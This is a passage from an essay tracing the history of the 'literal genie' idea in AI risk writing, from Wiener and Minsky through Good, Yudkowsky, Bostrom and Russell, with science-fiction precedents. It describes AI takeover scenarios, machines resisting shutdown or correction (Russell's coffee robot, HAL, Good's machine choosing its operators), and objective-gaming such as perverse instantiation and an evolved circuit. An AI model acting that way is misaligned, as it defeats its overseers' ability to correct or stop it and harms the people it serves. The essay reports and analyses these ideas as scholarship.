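Minsky's doubt goes further than Wiener's warning that people must put into the machine "the purpose which we really desire", because Minsky doubts that people always have such a purpose. Suppose somebody asks a machine to arrange their life so that they are happy in their work. They may want to be good at the job, to be home by five, and to be admired by colleagues who always work late. Even a machine that knew everything about this person would have to decide which wish should give way, because the person hasn't decided.

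Minsky's objection is too general, however. People can be clear about what they want from small tasks. The programmer who typed "delete \*$" knew exactly which files he wanted to delete, and the man at the desk knows he wants to be at the airport. The objection is much stronger for large requests, which are also the ones people would most like a very powerful machine to handle.

The third risk, which Minsky calls the "ultimate" one, arises when people build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. Turing had suggested in 1947 that a machine might alter its own instructions, but he was thinking of a pupil who learns. Minsky thinks people will be tempted to build such programs partly for the power and partly to avoid the effort of working out what they want. If a genie offered you three wishes, he asks, wouldn't the first be to have it tell you what you want the most?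 "The slightest accident of careless design" could lead machines this powerful to put their own goals ahead of ours.

The wisher asks the only genie in the passage to find out what he wants, which a literal genie, looking only at the wording of requests, couldn't do. The danger is that he lets the genie decide what he should wish for, and then has no independent way to tell whether the answer serves him or the genie.

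Minsky's examples of the third risk all come from fiction and describe different kinds of failure. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* are supposed to protect people from harm, and end up protecting them from themselves. They fit the literal genie model fairly well, because they pursue a stated goal and ignore everything else people care about. HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, decides that the crew can't properly appreciate the mission. The Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, has ambitions of its own, which makes it more like the jinni in the bottle. The thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis that later writers credit to Minsky is not among these examples. Minsky doesn't explain how a small design error would give a machine new goals, so he is warning about the third risk more than arguing for it.

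### Two versions of the afterword

Two versions of the afterword are online, both dated 1 October 1984. The one quoted so far is a later web version that, according to a note at the top, "was considerably revised." The other is a file on an MIT server titled *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*. It seems to be a working copy, since it repeats some passages in slightly different words. Neither is a reliable guide to the exact wording of the 1984 book.

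The argument is the same in both versions. The MIT file already has the intention-understanding programs, the three risks, the tales and the genie with three wishes, so if its date is right, Minsky added none of these when he revised the text for the web. Some of the changes alter the sense slightly. In the MIT file, leaving the means to servants is dangerous "no matter whether we program them or not", which makes it clearer that he means human servants too. The Mailman in that file has motives of its own. In the revised version it "evolves" new ambitions, which better fits the worry about programs that change themselves.

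The revision also adds the sentence "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," which is the plainest statement of the second risk. People who date that sentence to 1984 may be quoting something Minsky wrote later. In the MIT file, the same paragraph ends with the point that we aren't made with pure and unmixed wishes, "no matter how we may wish we were."

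## The genie as a superintelligence, 1965 to 2019

The idea behind Minsky's third risk, programs that make themselves more and more powerful, was nearly twenty years old when he described it. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, had published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." He also thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

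Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often omit this condition.

Good's condition covers only whether the machine will cooperate, so a docile machine could still be literal. If people asked how to keep it under control, it might reply "never switch me on", which is true but useless, like the answer that there is water in the eggplant. A machine that understood the question perfectly might also refuse to answer it. The condition is slightly circular too, because people would have to rely on the machine's advice about control before they had any control.

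In his other writings, Good describes the machine more like a politician than a genie. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a 1970 paper in which Good explains why a power switch may not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots, so people would have to watch its "motivation". Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to Barrat, he wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent a takeover.

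### A machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis

In a well-known thought experiment, someone gives a very powerful machine the single goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. More computing power improves the machine's chances, so it turns the Earth, including the people who wanted the answer, into computers.

The machine interprets the request correctly and may well deliver a correct proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had recently helped found an AI research institute, explains what has gone wrong in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He distinguishes a subgoal, which someone pursues for the sake of something else, from a supergoal, which they pursue for its own sake. For a mathematician, proving the hypothesis is a subgoal. It serves curiosity or a career, and it requires living people to read the proof.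 If the machine receives it as a supergoal, it loses that context, including the fact that nobody would want six billion people killed to get the answer.

At the time, Yudkowsky didn't find the scenario very worrying. He thought a machine intelligent enough to convert the solar system would notice that doing so would clash with its wider goals, if it had any. In his view, giving it only one goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

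Writers usually credit Minsky with the thought experiment, but there is little evidence for this. Yudkowsky's 2001 discussion of it doesn't mention him. The third edition (2009) of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, does. In a passage quoted in *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, they write that Minsky "once suggested" that such a program might take over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers, but they don't say where or when. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, credits Minsky by citing the textbook, although the machine Bostrom describes uses up the whole solar system, as Yudkowsky's does. The wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. He may well have suggested it in a talk or a conversation, but none of these works cites anything he wrote.

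In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis without needing a planet's worth of computers. This weakens the example a little, because it assumes the problem is hard enough to make that much computing useful. But the proof is not evidence against the thought experiment itself, which concerns a machine with no other goal and enough power to act on it.

### The Outcome Pump

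*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a story to show why a wish that sounds safe may not be. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump in your pocket, a small time machine that resets time unless the outcome you specify occurs.

The pump works by discarding runs of history. It has no mind, so it can't misunderstand or dislike you. Suppose you flip a fair coin, and the pump resets time in 99% of the runs that come up heads and 1% of those that come up tails. Half of all runs are heads and 1% of those survive, which is 0.5% of the total. Half are tails and 99% of those survive, which is 49.5%. The odds in favor of tails are therefore 99 to 1.

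The pump doesn't accept requests in English. You hold up a photograph to identify your mother and set the pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some invented numbers show how this happens:

| Outcome | Distance | Chance without the pump | Share of runs that survive | Chance × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
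| A firefighter carries her out | 30 metres | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| The gas main explodes | 100 metres | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The rescue is a hundred times as likely as the explosion without the pump, but the pump makes the explosion ten times as likely as the rescue because its setting rewards distance so steeply.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and every setting automatically counts heavily against futures in which the user presses it. The button is supposed to protect the user, like the handle that Wiener wanted in a self-steering car. But as the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills them. The pump avoids only futures in which someone presses the button, so it doesn't avoid one in which the user dies before pressing it.

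In Yudkowsky's story, if you add a condition that the building must not explode, your mother instead falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He argues that you ruled out the explosion only because you could foresee that it would kill her. You object to her death, which could happen in a vast number of other ways.

Specifying that she must survive doesn't solve the problem either, because she might survive with terrible burns, and you also care about her health and state of mind. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky thinks this list of values is finite but very long, and concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

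He divides genies into three kinds. You can safely ask the first kind to do whatever you should be wishing for. No wish is safe with the second kind, and the third kind isn't very powerful or intelligent. The Outcome Pump is the second kind, and adding conditions to a wish can't change that. A safe genie has to judge outcomes by your standards, and if it does, you don't need the conditions or even the wish.

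Yudkowsky also gives an example from biology of people overlooking solutions they would never choose. Some biologists expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

The claim about "an entire human morality" is stronger than the story supports. A firefighter may disagree with you about religion, politics and the value of dogs, and still rescue your mother in a way you're happy with. Yudkowsky answers that you can't predict which of your values a plan will involve. This matters less for a firefighter, who can do only a few things, than for a very powerful genie, which could throw your mother out of the solar system.

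In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about the complexity of human values, and so about what people would need to make a superintelligence want. He denies that it is about what such a machine could understand.

### The Golem Genie

In the story of the Outcome Pump, you have only a few seconds to make your wish. Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie, from 2012, gives humanity fifty years. It announces that it will return then, and that people must hand over the moral principles it will enforce.

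Even with fifty years and all of moral philosophy to draw on, people fail to find a safe goal to give the genie. If they tell it that pleasure is the only good, it fills the universe with digital minds that replay a single pleasant experience. Telling it to minimize suffering is no better, because, as Russell and Norvig had already pointed out in their textbook, people will always find some way to suffer, so a machine with that goal would do best to kill everyone as soon as possible.

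Philosophers have long used cases like these as objections to moral theories. In a seminar, an appalling consequence is a reason to reject a theory that nobody is acting on. Because the Golem Genie would act on the theory, people would need to find all the appalling consequences before the genie returned.

### Paperclips and perverse instantiation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, called the genie's trick "perverse instantiation", which occurs when a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set that goal. In one of his examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. When the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in people's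 brains. A more efficient machine would copy people's minds into computers and replay one minute of drugged bliss forever.

Bostrom writes the machine's goals in English as stand-ins for code. He accepts that the machine may understand that nobody meant it to meet its goal in the way it does, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code.

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI that runs a paperclip factory, with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into paperclips, and then much of the observable universe. Wiener's bottle factory had much the same goal, but it could do little more harm than bankrupting its owner, because it would have to stop buying glass when the money ran out. Bostrom's AI is powerful enough to continue without its owner's money.

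Bostrom argues that the machine might not stop even if it were asked only for at least a million paperclips, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it scores 1 if there are a million paperclips and 0 if there aren't, and it puts the probability that there are at 99.9999%. A recount that halves the remaining doubt raises its expected score from 0.999999 to 0.9999995. Stopping would not raise the score at all, and the goal includes no penalty for recounting. The machine might therefore keep counting, and build bigger and bigger computers to look for mistakes it could have missed.

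Asking for exactly a million has the same problem. Bostrom also considers a machine that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. This might work, but the first such plan could be the one that uses the whole galaxy.

Deducting a millionth of a point for each recount would solve the counting problem. The machine would stop, because a recount gains it only half a millionth. Bostrom allows that penalties for far-reaching effects might prevent this kind of failure. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book, adds that short time horizons should make huge investments less worthwhile. Bostrom's main claim is the more modest one that it is much easier to convince yourself you have a solution than to find one.

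Most of his cases are invented, but a few come from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the ones that score best. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular alternating signal, but gave the program no capacitors, which engineers normally consider essential. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers, and amplified them. It passed the test, but would presumably have failed with those computers turned off.

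The oscillator is good evidence that a search without any intelligence can satisfy a goal literally, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the program could not represent what the researchers wanted.

### A genie built to follow intent

Bostrom also uses "genie" for one possible design of a superintelligence, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one. The other designs he considers are an oracle, which answers questions; a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue its objectives in the world; and a tool, which would be like ordinary software, with no will of its own.

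A genie need not be literal under this definition. Bostrom says people should build one to obey the intention behind a command, because a literal genie might kill its user and everyone else the first time it acted. His ideal is a "super-butler" that looks for a reasonable interpretation of every order.

A genie that could predict its orders well enough wouldn't need to be given any, and Bostrom thinks it would then differ little from a sovereign. Being able to tell a genie to stop doesn't make it safer if its final goal has become carrying out the current command, because it will ignore the new one, as the broom does in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

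Bostrom suggests that a genie could describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before acting. In 1964, Wiener had wanted something similar for the nuclear button.

It is harder to specify what following someone's intent involves. Bostrom imagines telling the machine to take the "nicest" action. Because "nice" can also mean polite or fussy, the machine has to choose the meaning its programmers had in mind. In effect, they have told it to "Do What I Mean", the phrase Teitelman used for his spelling corrector. If they could write that instruction in a general form, they wouldn't need to mention niceness.

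Bostrom considers defining "what I mean" as what people would choose if they were smarter, knew more, and had more time to think. This returns him to a proposal from earlier in the book, that the machine work out what people would wish for under ideal conditions. So a genie that follows intent is possible in principle, but in 2014 he didn't know how to program one.

### Russell's formula

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had raised the problem briefly in the textbook. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he put it in mathematical terms. If a machine optimizes an objective that depends on only *k* of a situation's *n* variables, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

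The simplest case has two variables. A farmer has 100 acres, with *x* acres of wheat and *y* acres of woodland, so

*x* + *y* = 100, with *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0.

The farmer tells a machine to maximize *x*. Every acre of woodland is an acre without wheat, so the answer is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0.

Now suppose the farmer values each acre of woodland as much as 1,000 acres of wheat. A farm that is all wheat is worth 100 to the farmer, and one that is all woodland is worth 100,000. The machine still chooses *x* = 100, and would do so even if the 1,000 were a million, because its objective doesn't include the woodland's value.

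The argument works for any number of variables that share a fixed total, as long as increasing a listed variable always raises the score. If the machine left any land in an unlisted use, it could score higher by moving that land to a listed one. The highest-scoring allocation therefore gives no land to unlisted uses.

Extra conditions help only with the variables they constrain. Suppose the farm also has *z* acres of ponds, and the farmer requires at least 20 acres of woodland. The machine then chooses *x* = 80, *y* = 20 and *z* = 0, which leaves the minimum woodland and no ponds.

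Russell said "often" because there are exceptions. If wheat depended on insects from the woodland, so that the harvest was *x* × *y*, a machine told to maximize the harvest would keep 50 acres of each, since 50 × 50 is the largest product. It would do this even if nobody mentioned the woodland. The machine also has no reason to disturb things that don't compete with its objective. The argument therefore depends on how much of what people care about competes with what they ask for. That competition is much greater when a machine can use almost any land, energy or material than when it is weak.

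### A machine that doesn't know what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) calls this the King Midas problem and blames it on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. In one of his examples, someone asks for a cure for cancer, and the machine gives everybody tumours because that is the quickest way to test treatments.

Samuel's best defence was that a machine with no will won't resist correction. Russell's reply is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A machine with a fixed goal therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no desire to live.

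Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them mainly from how people behave.

Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 50 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −60. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

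(0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 60) = 6.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks the owner, who knows which case is true and refuses the bad plan, the expected value is

(0.6 × 50) + (0.4 × 0) = 30.

So the machine asks. If the owner says no, it learns that the plan was a bad one, and that it should stop.

The machine has a reason to ask its owner only while it is uncertain about the plan's value. If it is sure that the plan is worth 50, asking gains nothing, and if asking would cause even a slight delay, the machine should go ahead without it. A machine that is confident and wrong is as dangerous as one with a badly written objective. The owner's judgement matters too. If the owner answers at random, asking is worth only 3, half the value of going ahead, so the machine should ignore the owner.

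The remedy also assumes that people have preferences for the machine to learn. Minsky doubted this for large questions, and the machine's uncertainty about what someone wants helps little if that person hasn't decided. The remedy works best in cases like the woodland, where the farmer knows what the land is for but forgot to say.

### Wording, goals and values

These writers all describe a machine with far more than human ability, but they disagree about what makes it dangerous.

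| Machine | Literal about wording? | Literal about goals? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Not specified | Not specified | Whether it will accept control |
| The Riemann machine | No | Yes | The goal leaves out why anyone wants the answer |
| The Outcome Pump | No, it takes no words | Yes | Values too complex to write down |
| The Golem Genie | Yes | Yes | Values too complex to write down |
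| Bostrom's paperclip maker | No | Yes | Nothing in the goal limits the means |
| Bostrom's genie | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | How to define what people mean |
| Russell's optimizer | No | Yes | The objective leaves out things people care about |

Only the Golem Genie is clearly literal about wording, like the genies of folklore. In most of the other cases, the disaster would happen even if the machine understood English perfectly, because the mistake is in the goal.

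Russell's argument and Yudkowsky's are easy to confuse because both involve something the speaker left out. The farmer's values fit on one line, and the machine goes wrong because half of that line is missing. Yudkowsky claims that nobody could write a complete list of human values. Russell's result is mathematical and holds for any optimizer that meets its conditions, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about people, and examples can make it plausible but can't prove it. Careful drafting might be enough if he is wrong, but otherwise a powerful machine will have to get most of its values from somewhere other than a written list.

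## Inherited or rediscovered: how the image reached later writers

Bostrom's paperclip maker goes wrong in much the same way as the bottle factory Wiener described in 1960. Later writers on superintelligence either got the idea from Wiener, directly or indirectly, or worked it out again from the same fairy tales and frustrations with computers.

Pessimists Archive writes that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" those of his successors, but it gives no evidence, and the claim may be wrong. Bostrom and Russell both quote Wiener, but each had already described the problem in print without mentioning him. Minsky's afterword and Yudkowsky's essay on wishes don't mention him. My best guess from this pattern is that these writers rediscovered the problem and Wiener was credited as a forerunner later, though the case is weaker for Minsky than for the others.

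### Who names which tale

The table includes *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which Bostrom introduced his paperclip example, and Russell's 2014 Edge comment, which contains his formula.

| Text | Tales and stories it names | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 and 1964 | Sorcerer's apprentice, monkey's paw, fisherman and jinni; the golem in 1964 | The tellers of the tales, such as Goethe and Jacobs |
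| Minsky, 1984 | Faust, sorcerer's apprentice, monkey's paw, a genie with three wishes, *With Folded Hands*, *Colossus*, HAL, *True Names* | The novelists, but not Wiener |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Genies in general | The Open-Source Wish Project, but not Wiener |
| Bostrom, 2003 | None | Yudkowsky, but not Wiener |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The genie, as a type of machine | Wiener, Good, Minsky and Yudkowsky |
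| Russell, 2014 | Genie in the lamp, sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas | Nobody for the tales |
| Russell, 2019 | King Midas | Wiener |

The Open-Source Wish Project drafted wishes in the style of a contract. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* opens with the project's wish for immortality, version 1.1, which asks for a body that heals "three sigmas faster than the average". Yudkowsky evidently started from the old game of trying to outwit a genie, which people can play without having read any cybernetics.

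In a note to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that most of AI's pioneers didn't consider that their work might be dangerous. He names Wiener as an exception and quotes his sentence about "the purpose which we really desire". He adds that Minsky was writing about many of the key worries by 1984. Bostrom therefore knew of both men's concerns by 2014, eleven years after his paperclip example.

Russell gave Wiener more prominence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper he wrote with three colleagues, opens with the same sentence and calls it one of the earliest explanations of the problem. In 2019 he contributed an essay titled "The Purpose Put into the Machine" to *Possible Minds*, a collection that takes Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. Not everyone who cites Wiener accepts his warning. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who also wrote for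 the collection, praises Wiener's belief in the power of ideas but dismisses most AI dystopias as projections of "a parochial alpha-male psychology".

Editors of old manuscripts detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two scribes can write the same correct sentence independently, but if both leave out the same line, they probably had a common source. Wiener made a distinctive mistake when he listed the fisherman and the jinni as a tale about literal magic, although nobody in it makes a wish. None of the later texts in the table repeats it. He also made the monkey's paw indifferent, where Jacobs had made it cruel. Minsky cites the paw as a case of goals being misinterpreted "perhaps even maliciously", which is closer to Jacobs. Midas, Russell's favourite, isn't among the tales Wiener retold in *God and Golem*.

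These writers sometimes left evidence of copying from one another. Bostrom, for example, followed Russell and Norvig's textbook in crediting the Riemann thought experiment to Minsky. But looking for such evidence would miss a writer who read Wiener, remembered the general idea and chose better examples.

A missing citation is also weak evidence, and how weak depends on the kind of text. Suppose the chance that a writer knew Wiener's warning is 50% to begin with, and that writers who know it mention it in one blog post out of ten. Finding no mention in a post then lowers the chance to

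0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) ≈ 47%,

which is hardly a change. If the text is a scholarly book, and writers who know the warning would mention it eight times out of ten, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. (All these figures are invented.) Yudkowsky's text is a blog post and Minsky's is an informal essay at the back of a novella, so their silence doesn't tell us much.

### The essay in the archive

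Wiener's 1949 essay for the *New York Times* certainly had no influence on most of these writers, because it sat unpublished among his papers at MIT for more than sixty years. According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper, came across it in December 2012. The *Times* printed a long excerpt in May 2013, which Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* describes as the newspaper correcting its "grievous error".

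Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines remained available to anyone who wanted to read it, so the world did not have to rediscover it. Only one draft was lost. The 1954 edition of his popular book, the *Science* article and *God and Golem* were all in libraries, and *God and Golem* won a National Book Award in 1965.

There is better evidence that people weren't reading Wiener. On 21 July 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's essays appear, posted excerpts from the 1960 paper and was struck by how closely they matched the forum's ideas. The post paired Wiener's passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice with Yudkowsky's essay on wishes and his 2001 book-length paper. It paired another passage, on designers who lose track of how a machine reaches its conclusions, with the forum's debate about whether people would build AI as a tool or as an agent.

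In a second post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the contributor explains that the reading was part of a project for MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, and says that Wiener's concerns "parallel" those of Yudkowsky and the institute. If people there had commonly traced their ideas to Wiener, someone doing historical research for them would have had little reason to be struck by the resemblance. But this is one reader's reaction, six years after the essay on wishes, and it doesn't show what Yudkowsky had read in 2007.

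### Minsky and the colleague he didn't cite

Minsky is the hardest case to settle, because he could easily have learned of the warning. He joined MIT in 1958, and Wiener was there until he died in 1964. Wiener's dispute with Samuel ran in *Science* and concerned a program well known in AI. Simon's collaborator Allen Newell certainly knew Wiener's views. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, reports Newell's view that Wiener and others had exaggerated the dangers and overstated how rigid a machine's decisions have to be. Newell liked the comparison with magic but drew the opposite moral from it, and hoped computers would help people build "an enchanted land".

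AI researchers also had a reason to leave Wiener out. McCarthy later wrote, in a review of a book about the field's history, that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. This makes the missing citations harder to interpret, because researchers who were avoiding association with Wiener may have read him without saying so, or may not have read him.

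On the other hand, Minsky could have thought of sorcerers without Wiener, because he was writing about *True Names*, which is full of spells. Somebody looking for careless wishes to go with a story about magic would think of the apprentice and the monkey's paw fairly quickly. The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, says that Minsky first gave a speech about the novella at a science fiction awards banquet, and that this led to the invitation to write the afterword. (She dates it to 1983, a year earlier than the copies online.)

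Some of the tales may have reached both men at home. Musa Giuliano retells a story, which he considers highly dubious, about two of Minsky's students at MIT, Joel Moses and Gerald Sussman. At each student's bar mitzvah, his grandfather had taught him a secret spell for waking the golem of Prague. The two went to separate corners, wrote down their spells, and found that the spells matched. Minsky then came out of his office and told them that his own grandfather had given him the same spell, but that he hadn't believed it.

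McCorduck gives a more sober version. Minsky and Moses told her that their families claimed descent from Rabbi Loew, the legendary maker of the golem, and Moses said that Wiener had considered himself a descendant too. The researchers doubted that the belief had influenced them much. Still, two people can know the same tale without either having learned it from the other.

### Robots that follow orders

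The image could also have spread through science fiction, and there is direct evidence that science fiction influenced Minsky. Musa Giuliano quotes him as saying that after Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), "I never stopped thinking about how minds might work."

Asimov's "Runaround" is about conflicting orders. Its robots obey three laws: they must not injure people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the others. On Mercury, a man casually tells a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The expensive robot was built with an extra-strong drive to protect itself, and it ends up running in circles around the pool.

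Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 100/*d*², where *d* is its distance from the pool in metres. The two balance when

100/*d*² = 4, so *d* = 5.

The robot stays 5 metres away and never gets the selenium, because the order outweighs the danger farther out and the danger outweighs the order closer in. Its makers wrote down everything they wanted but weighted it badly.

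"Little Lost Robot" (1947) begins more like a genie story. An irritated physicist swears at a robot and tells it to go lose itself. He only wants to be left alone, but the robot takes him literally and hides among 62 identical robots. Musa Giuliano points out that comparisons between programs and spells treat language as text and leave out the expression in a speaker's voice. Anyone who heard the physicist's tone would have known what he meant. But Asimov's robot also has a first law that its makers have weakened, and it has come to think itself superior to people. By the time the robot psychologist Susan Calvin identifies it and it tries to attack her, it has much more in common with the jinni in the bottle.

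Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published the same year, is the closest match for Wiener. Its robots exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They stop people from doing anything risky and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Nobody has told them that people also want to run their own lives. The robots' instructions conflict here too, since they put guarding ahead of obeying when people order them to leave, but the disaster comes mostly from how literally they take their goal.

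In a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, published in the 1960s and translated in *The Cyberiad* (1974), the inventor Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with the letter *n*. His rival Klapaucius tests it by asking for Nothing. The machine sits still at first, and Trurl says it is doing nothing, as asked. Klapaucius insists that Nothing is different from idleness, and the machine starts removing things from the universe one by one. This is a clear case of literalness about wording, though Klapaucius was trying to catch the machine out and had no sensible intention for it to ignore. Unlike the apprentice's broom, the machine stops when he begs it to, but it can't put back most of what it has removed, because those things don't begin with *n*.

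HAL, in *2001* (1968), belongs with "Runaround". The film leaves HAL's motives fairly open, but in Clarke's novel its designers built it to report information accurately, and its orders require it to hide the mission's purpose from two of the crew. The strain leads to errors, the crew plan to disconnect it, and it kills to prevent that. The programmers' mistake was to give it two instructions that it couldn't carry out together. Minsky advised on the film and cited HAL in his afterword sixteen years later, so the influence here ran in both directions.

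Readers could have drawn quite different lessons about machines from these stories, and only Williamson's and Lem's are mainly about literalness. There is no sign that Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell took the idea from any one of them. Bostrom has complained that people talk about science fiction "for some bizarre reason" whenever machine intelligence comes up. Yudkowsky has warned against treating fictional events as evidence, but Musa Giuliano points out that Yudkowsky's own 2004 proposal for giving a machine human values uses two science fiction novellas to illustrate outcomes to avoid.

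### Spells with mistakes in them

Programmers had been comparing their work to magic for years before Minsky wrote. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a programmer types the correct incantation and the screen comes to life. He added that if one character of the incantation is out of place, "the magic doesn't work." Brooks thought that getting used to this demand for perfection was the hardest part of learning to program.

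Ten years later Harold Abelson and Gerald Sussman, the Sussman of the golem story, published *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* with Julie Sussman. It was the textbook for MIT's introductory programming course. Its first chapter compares programs to a sorcerer's spells and beginners to the sorcerer's apprentice, because they must learn to "anticipate the consequences of their conjuring."

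In Brooks's version the spell fails and nothing happens, while in the textbook it works but does something the beginner didn't expect, which is much closer to the genie. Both books, however, are about machines that follow each step exactly as written, and the remedy in both is to become a better programmer. The textbook says that master programmers can be reasonably sure their programs will do what they intended. Wiener and Minsky were worried about machines that find their own means to a goal, where careful programming of each step is not enough.

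Programmers' talk of magic could supply the image of the sorcerer's apprentice and the habit of blaming the wording, but someone still had to see that the mistake could lie in the goal rather than the steps. Wiener did this when thinking about machines that learn to win games, and Minsky when thinking about programs that turn wishes into code. The passages in the two programming books neither mention Wiener nor depend on his ideas.

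### What historians trace

Abbate finds that early fiction about computer networks excited researchers, gave them a sense of purpose, pointed them to new topics, and supplied shared metaphors and terms. The term "worm", for a program that spreads between computers, comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Her evidence is good because the people involved left testimony. Mark Pesce, who helped create a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the web, wrote that he was among those who had devoted their careers to realizing Vinge's vision. Nobody has left comparable testimony about where they first encountered the image of the literal genie.

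Other histories mostly follow different ideas. *Imagining the thinking machine* (2021) is about the cultural myth of the thinking machine, which grew up around AI between the 1950s and the early 1970s. pedrochaves, in *History of AI Risk Thought*, begins with Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might replace people as the dominant beings on Earth, and goes on to science fiction. Burden (2023) calls the problem of giving AI the right goals a refinement of concerns found in Butler, *Frankenstein* and Asimov. Starting with Butler and *Frankenstein* is reasonable for a history of the fear of machines in general, but it can't explain where the literal genie came from, because neither Butler's machines nor Frankenstein's creature takes anyone too literally.

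Newer accounts that start with Wiener have a similar weakness. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) traces the concern to *God and Golem*, and Arbesman, who retells the monkey's paw from the same book, notes that Christian had already made the connection. They are right that Wiener said it early, but that doesn't mean every later writer got it from him.

Musa Giuliano cites the psychologist Brian Lancaster, who found that the early golem stories had neither the obedient servant nor the danger that it would grow out of control. Lancaster thinks both were added later because attitudes to science changed. If he is right, part of what Wiener and Minsky took from an ancient legend was a fairly modern worry about technology.

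Writers also arrived at the idea without computers. In 1879 the philosopher William James wrote, in a passage that Musa Giuliano quotes, that a locomotive will take its train through an open drawbridge "as cheerfully as to any other destination." In Rudyard Kipling's poem "The Secret of the Machines" (1911), the machines warn that they can't forgive and that a slip in handling them is fatal. James and Kipling described machines that follow steps literally, decades before anyone had programmed a computer. The monkey's paw first appeared in print when Wiener was a schoolboy.

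## The objection that an intelligent machine would understand the request

Many people's first reaction to the paperclip maker is that such an intelligent machine wouldn't make such a basic mistake. A machine that can take over a galaxy must be very good at working out what is going on, including what people mean when they ask for things. If it can't tell that people don't want to be turned into paperclips, it probably can't outwit an army either.

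The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness and making the result the goal of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also give a high score to a tiny picture of a smiley face, so the machine might cover the galaxy with molecular smileys. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes Hibbard's 2006 objection that this story requires a machine that can control the galaxy but is "so unintelligent" that it can't tell a smiley from a human face.

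### A machine that knows it makes mistakes

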